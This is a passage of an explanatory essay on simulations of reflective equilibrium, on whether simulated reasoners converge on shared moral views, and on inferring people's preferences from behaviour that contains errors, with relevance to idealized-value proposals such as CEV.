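A fixed point is not always a global optimum, meaning a combination of theory and commitments with the highest score. The example has 1,163 × 2,186 = 2,542,318 combinations, leaving out the empty set of commitments. Freivogel compares them to the squares of a large chessboard. At each step the reasoner can look along only one row or column, so it may miss a better square that requires changing theory and commitments together. Beisbart and colleagues use the term "full" reflective equilibrium only for a global optimum in which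 the commitments are exactly what the theory implies.

The process must eventually stop. The reasoner replaces a theory or a set of commitments only with a better one, so every change raises the overall score. The reasoner therefore can't return to an earlier combination, which would have a lower score, and the number of combinations is finite.

This proof depends on a finite pool of sentences and a scoring rule that never changes. Yudkowsky's repeated question about wisdom has no such guarantee. Each wiser version of the person may apply a different standard, so a change that counted as progress in one round could count as a mistake in the next.

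### Five ordinary judgments

In Beisbart and colleagues' case C, the reasoner starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7. On the invented reading, many people hold these views. They believe that the drug should go to the five patients and that the trolley should be turned, but that it is wrong to push the man, to kill five people for the sake of one, or to kill one stranger for another. The five views are consistent, but neither of the two general principles fits them all.

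| Step | Revises | Result | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theory | Principles 2 and 3 | 0.9705 |
| 2 | Commitments | Accepts 2, 3, 5, 6, 7; rejects 1 and 4 | 0.9867 |
| 3 | Theory | Principle 2 only | 0.9908 |
| 4 | Commitments | Accepts 2, 5, 6, 7; rejects 1 and 4; no view on 3 | 0.9918 |
| 5 and 6 | Both | No change | 0.9918 |

In step 1, the reasoner could adopt a theory that just lists all five judgments. That theory would account for them almost perfectly, but it would be so unsystematic that it would score only 0.8178 overall. "Never kill" on its own scores 0.9517, and adding the judgment about the drug as a second principle raises the score to 0.9705. Principles 1 and 7 together would score the same, so the reasoner picks one of the two pairs at random. In this example, they pick 2 and 3.

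"Never kill" forbids turning the trolley, so in step 2 the reasoner reverses their judgment about the trolley, accepts the new principle, and rejects "save the most lives". The commitments now match the theory exactly.

The process continues, however, because the theory can still become simpler. In step 3, removing sentence 3 from the principles gains 0.55 × 1/49 = 0.0112 in systematicity but loses 0.35 × 1/49 = 0.0071 in account, because no principle now supports the judgment about the drug. In step 1, the same omission would have lost 0.0300 in account, because the theory fitted the commitments badly and squaring made one more misfit reduce account by more.

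In step 4 the reasoner drops the judgment that the drug should go to the five patients, which their only principle does not imply. This regains the 0.0071 in account. Because it is the second starting judgment to be dropped, it lowers faithfulness by 0.10 × 3/49 = 0.0061. The net gain is 0.001, so the reasoner ends up with no view on whether to save five patients or one.

This is a full equilibrium and one of two global optima. If the random choice in step 1 had gone the other way, the reasoner would have arrived at "save the most lives". They would then have denied that it is wrong to push the man, and would have had no view on killing one stranger to save another.

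Beisbart and colleagues find these results plausible, since a symmetrical starting point should lead to a tie, but the results look less attractive once the sentences are filled in. The starting views contradicted neither one another nor any fact, yet the reasoner reversed one and dropped another to get a simpler theory, and a random draw decided which ones. With slightly different weights, 0.12 on faithfulness and 0.53 on systematicity, the reasoner would have kept the judgment about the drug. Beisbart and colleagues report that a region of weights around theirs gives the same results, but case C evidently lies near the edge of that region.

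Their case B is more reassuring. The reasoner accepts sentences 2 to 5, and so believes both that one must never kill and that one should turn the trolley. The process removes "never kill", because the other three judgments all follow from "save the most lives". Most people would expect a method of reflection to make this kind of repair.

### A thousand runs, then half a million

To see how the model behaves more generally, Beisbart and colleagues ran two sets of 500 simulations. In the first, they kept the seven sentences, the links and the weights but drew the starting commitments at random. The process reached a global optimum in 95% of the runs, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria. In the second, they used their four hand-picked starting points and drew the weights at random. The process reached a global optimum in 88% of these runs, and 65% of those optima were full equilibria.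 The reasoner therefore reached a full equilibrium in about 71% of the runs in the first set and 57% in the second.

These runs are good evidence that the method can be specified without contradiction, since one working model is enough to establish that. The specification is also clear enough for others to follow. In the *Introduction* to their 2024 study, Freivogel and Cacean describe a second program, written in Python, that reproduces the results of the original Mathematica version.

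The high success rates hold up less well outside the original example. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), by Freivogel and Cacean, uses 200 random sets of logical links over six to nine sentences, with 20 random starting points for each number of sentences and 36 combinations of weights. It also tests two changes to the model. The first replaces the squares in the scoring formulas with a straight line, so that every departure counts equally. Freivogel and Cacean point out that nothing in the original justifies the squares, though Freivogel's thesis suggests that small departures from the ideal should matter less than large ones. The second makes the reasoner more realistic by letting them change their attitude to only one sentence per step, instead of comparing every possible theory or set of commitments.

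With four versions of the model, this makes 576,000 set-ups. The table gives percentages of the distinct fixed points that each version reached. The last column covers only runs that began with inconsistent commitments.

| Version | Global optima | Full equilibria | Inconsistency repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: squares, compares all options | 76% | 9% | 46% |
| Straight line, compares all options | 73% | 23% | 42% |
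| Squares, one change per step | 33% | 5% | 45% |
| Straight line, one change per step | 45% | 20% | 64% |

The first column comes from the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, the second from *Full RE States* and the third from *Consistency*. The original version still usually finds a global optimum, but only 9% of its fixed points are full equilibria. The greater variety of weights probably doesn't fully explain this, since 57% of fixed points in the seven-sentence example were still full equilibria when the weights were random. The random links probably matter more. In the original example, two of the seven sentences each settle almost everything else, and few random sets of links would contain such powerful principles.

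A low rate of full equilibria is not necessarily a failure, since, as Freivogel and Cacean note, someone who only wants to understand a subject better may be satisfied with less. The last column is more worrying. In the original version, more than half of the fixed points that came from inconsistent starting views were still inconsistent. The process seldom introduces inconsistency, though. In all four versions, fewer than 5% of the fixed points that came from consistent views were inconsistent.

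The best result is often not unique either. In *General Ensemble Properties*, Freivogel and Cacean report that 58% of the set-ups had more than one global optimum, so a tie like the one in case C is not a rare accident. (Whether different reasoners end up agreeing is a separate question, which Freivogel (2023) studies in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* with the same model.)

### Who sets the weights

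The outcome depends on three weights, and nobody has an independent argument for any particular choice. Beisbart and colleagues accept this and suggest that one set of weights might be characteristic of the method, that the right weights might vary with the topic, or that each reasoner might be free to choose their own. The last option would make the method's advice much less specific. To find characteristic weights, they propose looking for those that produce the results that supporters of reflective equilibrium expect. This is a reasonable way to fit a model, but the plausibility of the results would then no longer be evidence for the method.

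They also argue that reflection always involves these weights, because anyone who reflects on their views has to decide how many judgments to sacrifice for a simpler theory. Most informal accounts leave this decision out. That is a fair defence of the model, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which of two idealized reasoners to listen to.

The straight-line versions show how much can depend on the choice of weights. When the theory contradicts a starting judgment, keeping the judgment lowers the score by the account weight divided by n, and giving it up lowers the score by the faithfulness weight divided by n. Every such conflict is therefore decided by which weight is greater. In an appendix, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, Freivogel and Cacean prove that all global optima are full equilibria when account has the greater weight, and that all of them are as faithful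 as possible to the starting point when faithfulness does. In the simulations, contradictions in the starting views always disappeared on one side of the line where the two weights are equal, and never on the other. A change from 0.29 to 0.31 in one weight could therefore turn a reasoner who never gives up a starting judgment into one who gives up every judgment that conflicts with the theory. Squaring makes the transition gradual, but it doesn't determine which weights to use.

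Freivogel proves that the model fails badly if faithfulness is set to zero and the theory decides everything. Every theory with a single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity, however little it implies, which Freivogel considers a flaw in the measure. Without faithfulness, a reasoner can therefore reach a global optimum by accepting any single consistent sentence and only what follows from it. In the trolley example, a reasoner whose only moral opinion was that the drug should go to five patients would have a perfect score.

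A different approach would replace the weights with probabilities. A person is then in equilibrium if they accept exactly what follows from the maximally comprehensive theory they consider most probable. This removes the need for a formula that trades simplicity against fit, but it requires the person to compare the probabilities of complete theories. That is demanding for someone who is unsure even about individual cases such as trolley problems.

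### Tidy prejudices

An old objection to reflective equilibrium is that it is too conservative. If the method only makes a person's views fit together, someone who starts with prejudices may end up with coherent prejudices, which critics summarise as "garbage in, garbage out". Peter Singer raised a version of this objection in 1974, as did Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath in 2010.

Beisbart and colleagues reply that the degree of conservatism depends on the weight of faithfulness. Freivogel tested the objection with simulations in the thesis and in a poster, *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* He returned to it in an article, *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?* (2024). For the poster, Freivogel compared the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. "Streamlining" finds the smallest set of principles behind the starting commitments and adopts exactly what follows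 from them. "Simplistic adaptation" keeps the starting commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random.

The comparison covered 11,250 set-ups with two choices of weights. With one choice, the model did worse than streamlining at moving away from the starting point, and worse than simplistic adaptation at removing inconsistency. With the other, which heavily emphasized account and systematicity, it did better on both measures and also found simpler theories than streamlining did. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative. The simulations support the slightly weaker claim that it need not be too conservative if the weights are well chosen.

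The simulations also measure only some of what the critics had in mind. A reasoner can move a long way in the wrong direction, so distance from the starting point doesn't measure improvement. Consistency doesn't rule out prejudice either. Freivogel proves that a view with a perfect score remains a global optimum whatever the weights are. For example, a reasoner who starts with "never kill" and accepts exactly what follows from it gets the maximum for account, systematicity and faithfulness, and so will never change that view. The same would be true of a reasoner who starts with a racist principle and accepts exactly what follows from it.

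The model therefore revises untidy views more than tidy ones. The ordinary judgments in case C had to be revised because they did not follow from a single principle, while a fanatic with one principle would have nothing to revise. Supporters of reflective equilibrium can fairly reply that the fanatic's principle would conflict with the fanatic's other beliefs, about people's capacities or what it is like to suffer. But the model would register that conflict only if those beliefs were already in the pool.

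### What the modeller supplies

The invented reading of case C shows how much the result can depend on which sentences are in the pool. Suppose the modeller adds an eighth sentence: "Save the most lives, but never by using someone's death as a means." It implies all five of the starting judgments, because the person on the side track dies as a side effect of turning the trolley, while the man on the bridge would be the means of stopping it. The reasoner then no longer chooses randomly between two one-sided moralities. In step 1, they adopt the new sentence as their only principle. In step 2, they accept it and its consequences, keep all five starting judgments, and reach a perfect score of 1.

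The reasoner in the original example could not have thought of this principle, because the model has no step for inventing sentences. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of simplicity counts how many principles there are, not how complicated each one is. They suggest that the modeller can leave complicated principles out of the pool. A modeller would then exclude the eighth sentence if they considered it a complicated exception, but include it if they considered it a sound distinction. In effect, the modeller would decide whether the reasoner continues to believe that one should turn the trolley.

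The modeller also supplies the logical links, all of which are strictly deductive. A statistical generalisation, for instance, can't account for a judgment unless it logically implies that judgment. Beisbart and colleagues say the same mathematics could cover weaker kinds of support if one interpreted the links more loosely, but they leave this to later work.

Another simplification is that all commitments count equally. People tend to feel much more strongly about pushing the man than about turning the trolley, and this would break the tie in case C. Separate weights for each commitment would have been easy to add, but were left out because they would have meant more numbers to justify.

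Many philosophers would consider the lack of background theories the model's most important omission. They distinguish narrow reflective equilibrium, which concerns only judgments and principles, from wide reflective equilibrium, which also takes into account what the person believes about psychology, society and the rest of the world. The model looks narrow, but Beisbart and colleagues suggest widening it either by including links that hold only given the background theories or by adding a fixed theory that the reasoner may not contradict.

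Either change would add background knowledge, but that knowledge would stay fixed throughout the run. In idealized-value proposals, a person's knowledge is usually supposed to grow. Fred could not have worked out which box held the diamond just by adjusting his judgments and principles to each other. A modeller could run the process, add the missing fact and run it again. The model covers only the part of idealization that makes views coherent, so another procedure would have to supply the facts.

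### From seven sentences to a real moral view

A real moral view involves far more than nine sentences. In their *Summary*, Freivogel and Cacean mention Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article "The Trolley Problem", which has 25. That allows 3^25, or about 850 billion, sets of commitments, and the original model would have to consider all of them each time the reasoner revises their judgments. The versions that change one sentence at a time could handle a pool of that size, but their fixed points were less often global optima, and the share fell as the pool grew. Those results are averages over all the weights, and when systematicity counted for more than account, the straight-line version with single changes did as well as the versions that compare every set. Freivogel and Cacean nevertheless warn that pools of six to nine sentences are not a solid basis for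 predictions about larger ones.

When a fixed point and a global optimum differ, someone has to decide which should guide the person. The fixed point is where the person would arrive by reflecting in the prescribed way. The global optimum scores higher, but the person might never reach it. In the 2024 simulations, the original process could reach only 49% of the global optima from the given starting points. Beisbart and colleagues lean towards treating the process as a means to a good state, but note that others might say that following the right steps is what justifies a view. The same choice arises for idealized-value proposals, and phrases like "what people would want after reflection" seem to imply choosing the fixed point, even when another view scores higher.

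In both cases, the simulations can show how often a reasoner finds a high-scoring view and how the answer changes with the weights, the links and the starting point, but not whether a high-scoring view is a good one. The authors wrote the scoring rule, and the program contains no other standard to compare it with. To test whether the views are good, one could run the process on real people's judgments and ask those people whether they endorse the result. Case C might be a good first test, since the reasoner there gives up a judgment about the five patients that many people would presumably want to keep.

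## Simulating whether many reasoners reach the same equilibrium

The reasoner in case C reflected alone, but an idealized-value proposal for a group has to idealize many people. This is easiest if they all reach the same view. CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Ku's program can combine wishes that differ, but the outcome depends on the rule for combining them, and such a rule caused the trouble in Bostrom's imaginary parliament.

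Some philosophers also hold that a good method of inquiry should lead rational people to agree if they follow it faultlessly, and Michael Smith seems to think that there are moral facts only if rational inquirers would converge on a common moral view. Kelly and McGrath (2010) argued that people who use reflective equilibrium may still disagree because they started from different views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) that even people who start from the same views can end up disagreeing, because the method leaves them choices along the way.

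### Ten agents and 32 cases

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated agents consider cases one at a time, much as philosophers consider new thought experiments. Each case is a list of five yes-or-no features, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features that can differ from the central case for the rule to still apply. With a tolerance of 0.2, a rule covers its central case and the five cases that differ from it in one feature.

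An agent may have an intuition about whether a case falls under the rule. If the intuition agrees with the rule, or the agent has no intuition, the agent applies the rule. If the intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can move the central case, adjust the tolerance, drop the intuition or postpone the decision. "Rule-changers" usually move the central case, "tolerance-changers" usually adjust the tolerance, and a third type picks a strategy at random. Agents never reverse a verdict or consider a case more than twice, so every agent is certain to finish with a rule that fits all its verdicts.

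Baumgaertner and Lassiter give a four-feature example that shows how two agents can come to disagree. The interpretation of the features used here is invented. The agents want to know which acts are wrongful deception, and the four features are that the speaker states a falsehood outright, the listener believes it, the speaker profits, and the listener suffers harm. Both agents start with a profitable lie that harms nobody (YYYN) as their central case, and their rule covers any case that differs from it in at most one feature. They then meet a misleading hint that does harm (NYYY), and both feel that it is wrongful. Their rule does not cover it, because it differs from the central case in two features. Changing either the first or the last feature of the central case would fix this, so the agents can end up with different central cases.

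| Act | If the new central case is NYYN | If the new central case is YYYY |
|---|---|---|
| Outright lie, no harm (YYYN) | Wrongful | Wrongful |
| Misleading hint, harm (NYYY) | Wrongful | Wrongful |
| Outright lie, harm (YYYY) | Not wrongful | Wrongful |
| Misleading hint, no harm (NYYN) | Wrongful | Not wrongful |

If the agents choose at random, they may disagree from then on, even though neither has made a mistake. The order of the cases can also determine which rule an agent adopts. An agent who has already condemned the harmful lie cannot adopt NYYN, since that rule would permit the lie, and an agent who has already condemned the harmless hint cannot adopt YYYY.

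One of the two outcomes is absurd because it condemns a harmless hint and excuses a harmful lie. A rule based on similarity cannot reflect that harm makes deception worse. Most people would notice the absurdity and choose the other central case, so people would probably avoid some of the agents' divergence.

### What the agents had to share

A run with ten agents can end in anything from one shared equilibrium to ten different ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter gave the agents more and more in common.

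| What the agents had in common | Number of equilibria |
|---|---|
| Very little | Close to ten on average |
| The same starting rule | Fewer, but more as the agents have more intuitions |
| Also a ranking of features, so that they change less important ones first | Slightly fewer again |
| Also the same strategy, order of cases and number of intuitions | Low, except among agents who choose strategies at random |

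The 32 cases allow 128 rules, not counting those that accept everything or nothing. If ten agents each picked one of these rules at random, they would hold about 9.7 different rules on average. Agents with little in common therefore agree about as often as expected by chance.

Exact agreement is a strict test, so Baumgaertner and Lassiter also counted rules as substantially overlapping if they had the same tolerance and their central cases differed in at most two of the five features. This is fairly lenient, since two such rules with a tolerance of 0.2 can disagree about 8 of the 32 cases. Even so, agents who started with the same rule and saw the cases in the same order ended up without substantial overlap more than half the time.

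Tolerance-changers agreed more than rule-changers because a tolerance can only go up or down, while a central case can change in five places. But a tolerance-changer who starts with a low tolerance and meets a run of cases that seem wrong to include may tighten the rule until it excludes every case, even its own central one. If a group agreed in this way, its rule would give no guidance.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter reason that if agents can diverge even under such favourable conditions, people reflecting separately are unlikely to do better. They designed the model so that every agent would reach an equilibrium, and they expect more realism would only make agreement harder. However, the ban on reversing verdicts, which guarantees that each agent finishes, can also keep agents from agreeing because it makes differences caused by accidents of timing permanent. They recognise this trade-off,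 but it weakens the inference to people, who can return to an early case and change their minds.

The agents' intuitions, which are random in most runs, also make convergence harder. The 32 cases can be sorted into accepted and rejected ones in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) ways, and only the sortings produced by the 128 rules and the two trivial ones fit a rule exactly. An agent with an intuition about every case will therefore almost certainly have to override some of its intuitions, and each conflict is another chance for agents to diverge.

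Baumgaertner and Lassiter also ran simulations in which the agents' intuitions followed a pattern: agents were inclined to accept only cases that had a certain key feature, and to reject only cases that lacked it. They were surprised that this helped only when at most about a tenth of the cases came with intuitions. The reason may be that the model has no rule that covers exactly the cases with the key feature, because a rule that tolerates a difference in one feature also tolerates a difference in the key feature. The more of these intuitions the agents had, the more often they had to override them.

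### From 870 starting points to 22 views

Freivogel studies convergence using the model of Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in which the reasoner sees the whole pool of sentences at once and may revise any judgment. Freivogel examines whether two reasoners reach exactly the same view, whether their views at least come closer, and whether reflection rules anything out. The last question addresses critics' suspicion that "anything goes" in reflective equilibrium. Freivogel counts only full equilibria that the process reaches, and weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10.

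For the first two questions, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of links among seven sentences, with two random starting points for each. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. The other 23% could lead to several, depending on how the reasoner broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 27% of those pairs both led to the same one. Freivogel considers this respectable for random starting points, but expects larger groups to do worse.

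To measure whether views come closer, Freivogel calls two views compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%. Part of this large increase came from reasoners removing contradictions within their own views, since a self-contradictory view is incompatible with every other view and a full equilibrium never contradicts itself. Compared sentence by sentence, the views became only slightly more similar.

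Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. This happens when any theory covering both reasoners' judgments would be unattractively complicated. Each reasoner adopts a simpler theory, the two theories conflict, and each then revises their judgments to fit their own theory.

Freivogel took 30 sets of links and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. In the median case, 870 starting points led to only 22 different full equilibria. Reflection therefore rules out most complete views. This is partly because the scoring rule favours theories with few principles. Seven sentences and their negations allow at most 14 theories with a single principle.

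The results for individual sentences are less reassuring, because in all 30 sets every sentence survived in some equilibrium and its negation in another. We would expect this from Freivogel's own proof about perfect scores, since a reasoner who starts with the negation of a principle can be as secure as one who starts with the principle. If the pool contained "one must never kill", reflection alone would not settle whether that is true.

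Freivogel does not think this is a problem for reflective equilibrium. People who begin in different situations may be justified in holding different views, and anyone who learns of a sharp disagreement has a reason to keep reflecting. From a single starting point, only 8 of 30,879 runs left every sentence open. This is a good answer to the charge that the method permits anything, but the designer of a machine that needs one goal would still have to choose among 22 views or find a way to combine them.

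### Agreement on one shared principle

A group may not need to agree on everything. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls accepted that free societies will always contain several reasonable moral and religious doctrines. He hoped that their followers could still accept the same political conception of justice, each for their own reasons, and called this an overlapping consensus. He argued that it was possible but did not try to show that it would happen.

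Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, simulated the conditions under which reasoners might reach an overlapping consensus. The model uses 17 sentences: four doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception. Each doctrine implies, denies or ignores each everyday judgment at random. The reasoners start with views on the everyday judgments only and revise their views one sentence at a time, which Lohse considers closer to what citizens can manage than comparing every possible view. Lohse ran 70,000 simulations, mainly varying how the doctrines relate to the political conception, and recorded how often the reasoner ended up accepting that conception.

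| Relation of a doctrine to the political conception | Acceptance if no doctrine has this relation | Acceptance if all four do |
|---|---|---|
| Implies it | 33.5% | 74.5% |
| Has no connection with it | 39.4% | 0% |
| Contradicts it | About 40% | 0% |

Rawls seems to have assumed that doctrines must actively support the shared political conception, and these results are consistent with that assumption. Without any such support, acceptance averaged 33.5%, but this depended on an unusual relation in which anyone who rejects a doctrine is committed to the conception. When three or four doctrines had this relation, nearly every reasoner accepted the conception, because reasoners usually rejected more doctrines than they accepted. Lohse could not think of a real doctrine and conception related in this way.

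The result for unconnected doctrines follows from the design. The reasoners start with no political judgments, so if no doctrine bears on the political conception, they have no reason to accept it. Lohse acknowledges this and proposes adding political judgments that the conception could explain by itself. A citizen might then accept it on its own merits, contrary to what Rawls assumed. Lohse also suggests letting citizens share some political judgments, as people who grow up under the same constitution might. Another suggestion is to add rival conceptions, which would probably make agreement harder.

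Each percentage is the chance that one randomly chosen reasoner accepts the conception, not the chance that a whole society does. If all four doctrines support the conception and 74.5% of citizens accept it, it has a solid majority, but if ten citizens' results were independent, all ten would accept it only about 5% of the time. Their results would be linked, because citizens of one society reason about the same doctrines. Lohse adds that a high rate of acceptance might come from structures that eliminate the diversity Rawls wanted to preserve, and that further argument, perhaps empirical, would be needed to show that any actual conception of justice has the required support.

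### Which results depend on the design

Baumgaertner and Lassiter advise against comparing their model directly with that of Beisbart, Betz and Brun, because the two models represent different kinds of reflection. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* concludes that results depend crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and does not generalise about how well the variants perform. The percentages above are therefore poor estimates of how often people would agree.

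Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model and the one Freivogel used, for example, have opposite implications for whether limiting people's initial judgments would bring them together. In the first, fewer intuitions mean fewer conflicts and so less divergence among agents. In the second, a reasoner with fewer judgments has less to decide between rival theories, so ties should become more common.

A few findings are more robust because they appear in models built quite differently. Freivogel's reasoners compare all the available theories and can revise anything, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents see one case at a time and cannot revise verdicts. In both, reasoners with different starting points usually finish in different places, and those who start with more in common tend to finish closer together. Even identical starting points don't guarantee the same result, and a single tie with two outcomes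 is enough to show this without statistics.

The models also share an omission. None of these reasoners ever learns what the others think.

### Reasoners who hear about disagreement

In *Seeking a reflective equilibrium in the face of disagreement*, Tersman (2024) argues that someone who finds that equally competent people reject one of their judgments should stop treating it as a considered judgment and leave it out of the process (summarised in Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025, the introduction to a collection in *Synthese*). Two people who did this would start with fewer disagreements. Tersman admits that having fewer judgments is more likely to leave the choice of theory open, which is the problem of ties again. The proposal also requires people to recognise who is as competent in ethics as they are, and people who disagree about a great deal may doubt each other's competence.

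Baumgaertner and Lassiter tried a different remedy in a second model from the same collection. Seven agents announce their verdicts to their neighbours, who use them mainly to break ties between their own intuitions and rules. A neighbour with no intuition about a case may also change their rule if it conflicts with the announced verdict. This time, all the intuitions fit one correct rule. When every agent had an intuition about every case, the largest group of agents in agreement always found that rule, whether or not the agents could communicate. This supports the suspicion that random intuitions caused much of the earlier divergence.

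When the agents were given only the three intuitions needed to identify the rule, spread among them in varying numbers of copies, communication helped but was far from sufficient. Agents with more neighbours did better, but the largest group to find the rule averaged only 1.66 of the seven agents. Brun, Betz and Beisbart call the study promising evidence that agreement between people is feasible. Baumgaertner and Lassiter are more cautious, because the rule a connected group settles on can depend on who speaks first.

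Brun, Betz and Beisbart, whose model Freivogel and Lohse used, also report Freivogel's conclusion that the objection from lack of agreement fails because reflection promotes consensus. Whether it fails depends on how much agreement the objector wanted. Freivogel's results are strong evidence against the view that reflection leaves everybody where they started, but they offer little support for the hope that everybody will reach a single answer. Freivogel himself recommends accepting that several views can be justified.

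Language models that can talk may overstate how much people would agree, unlike simple agents that cannot talk, which may understate it. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of language models, given personas anchored to people's beliefs, ended in agreement more often than the human groups they were imitating.

Real people might find agreement easier or harder to reach than all these agents do. Their starting judgments are not random, since they share a biology and often an upbringing, and this should make agreement easier. But they also have far more than seven sentences or 32 cases to think about, which leaves more room for ties and choices and could make agreement harder. Lohse suggests surveying the judgments that citizens actually hold, working out how the doctrines in their society bear on them, and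 starting the simulations from these instead of random inputs.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities reach a shared equilibrium, it is largely because their members influence one another. For example, courts follow precedent, and teachers tell students which verdict on a thought experiment most philosophers accept. If so, a programmer who wanted people to have "grown up farther together", as CEV requires, would have to decide who hears from whom and in what order. Those choices could determine what the group agrees on, even if every member reflects without error.

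## Correcting choices for mistakes, by inference and by asking people

The simulated reasoners revised whole systems of judgments. A narrower kind of idealization removes one specific error, such as a false belief or a moment of temptation, to work out what the person would have chosen without it. Fred's choice of box was an example, but somebody had specified his error in advance. Computer scientists have tried to infer such errors from behaviour. Economists have shown people their own conflicting choices and asked which they would like to change.

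### Watching someone walk to lunch

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour. A program observes what someone does and looks for a reward function (a score for each outcome) that would make the behaviour sensible. These methods usually assume that people are nearly rational and that their mistakes are random noise, so a systematic mistake can be misread as a preference. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, a program may accurately predict the next cigarette but wrongly infer that the person values smoking.

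*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to argue for building specific errors into the model. Its simulated agents walk around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. An agent may have false beliefs about which places are open, and may make plans that it later abandons.

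The abandoned plans come from hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110 ÷ 2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100 ÷ 31 = 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 110 ÷ 32 = 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on the 30th day, when the $100 is available immediately.

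Alice, a "naive" agent, does not foresee such changes. She prefers the café and takes the shortest route there, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth, a "sophisticated" agent, has similar tastes but knows she would go into the shop if she passed it, so she takes a longer route that avoids it. Both also make random mistakes. The probability that they choose an action is proportional to e^(α × expected value), so they choose at random if α is 0 and almost always choose the best action if α is large.

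The program goes through combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of agent, calculates how probable each would make the observed walk, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is, given that walk.

A two-option version with invented numbers shows why the built-in errors matter. Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer the café or the doughnuts. She takes the road to the café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although another doughnut shop was closer.

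| Explanation | Takes the café road | Turns in for doughnuts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers doughnuts, makes random slips | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Prefers the café, makes random slips | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Prefers the café, gives in to temptation half the time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

If random slips are the only possible error, explaining the walk takes one slip under either preference, so the probability that Alice prefers the café stays at 50%. If people who prefer the café can be tempted, the probability rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.09) = 83%, even though she ate doughnuts.

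The full program reaches similar conclusions. Unless Alice is very erratic, it infers that she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not so much more that she could have resisted them. In another test, the program observed an agent who ate doughnuts at two lunches and took Beth's detour to the café at a third. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version that did not model temptation concluded that the agent prefers doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

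False beliefs can also explain a choice. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she might have set out for noodles without knowing this, then settled for the café. The program allows for both this explanation and the possibility that she was avoiding temptation.

### Other people as the check

Evans and colleagues checked whether these inferences were plausible by comparing them with people's judgments. They told 120 people that the agent knew which places were open, and showed them two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café. People who then saw Alice's walk gave the highest rating to the explanation that she had given in to temptation, while those who saw Beth's walk gave the highest rating to the explanation that she was avoiding temptation.

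Another 71 people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. For both walks, they and the program agreed on which three of the four kinds of explanation were most likely. Two random rankings of four items have the same top three one time in four, so a match on either walk is fairly weak evidence.

Finally, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of them thought that the agent preferred the café. The reported margin of error is 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split. Its closeness to the program's 59% also means little, because 54% is a share of people and 59% is a degree of confidence. But if people had only counted meals, almost all of them would have said doughnuts, so many evidently allowed for temptation.

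Human observers are a reasonable check on inferences about lunch, though Evans and colleagues list finding alternatives as a priority. Observers may share the modeller's assumptions about what counts as an error, in this case that Alice's real preference is the one she has at a distance. Suppose instead that she loves doughnuts, that her friends have shamed her into a diet, and that half the time the smell of doughnuts makes her forget the shame. The walk still has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but now the plan is the mistake and the doughnut is her real preference. This explanation would fit all her later lunches equally well.

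### Five accounts of the same behaviour

The trouble with Alice is an instance of a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that a machine is given what the person would do in every situation and only has to work out which planner and reward function produced that behaviour.

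Every reward function remains possible, because some planner would turn it into exactly that behaviour. Applied to Alice, their argument allows at least these accounts:

| What Alice values | How she plans |
|---|---|
| The café more than doughnuts | Sensibly, but with a weakness for nearby treats |
| Nothing | She behaves as Alice does, whatever her values |
| Doing what Alice does at each moment | She picks the most rewarding action |
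| Not doing what Alice does at each moment | She picks the least rewarding action |
| Doughnuts more than the café | With the same weakness, but aiming for the opposite of what she values |

All five predict every step she takes, so the ambiguity remains even though the machine can already predict everything she does. Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless, such as whether to double all the scores, and others disappear once the program has observed someone in enough different environments.

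The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the rewards. Any correct account contains enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The three accounts in the middle of the table consist of little more than that description, while the sensible account must also specify her weakness.

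Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe her behaviour, 1,020 to describe the account on which she values nothing, and 1,100 to describe the sensible account. If each extra bit halves an account's probability, the sensible account is 2^80 (about 10^24) times less likely than the one on which she values nothing.

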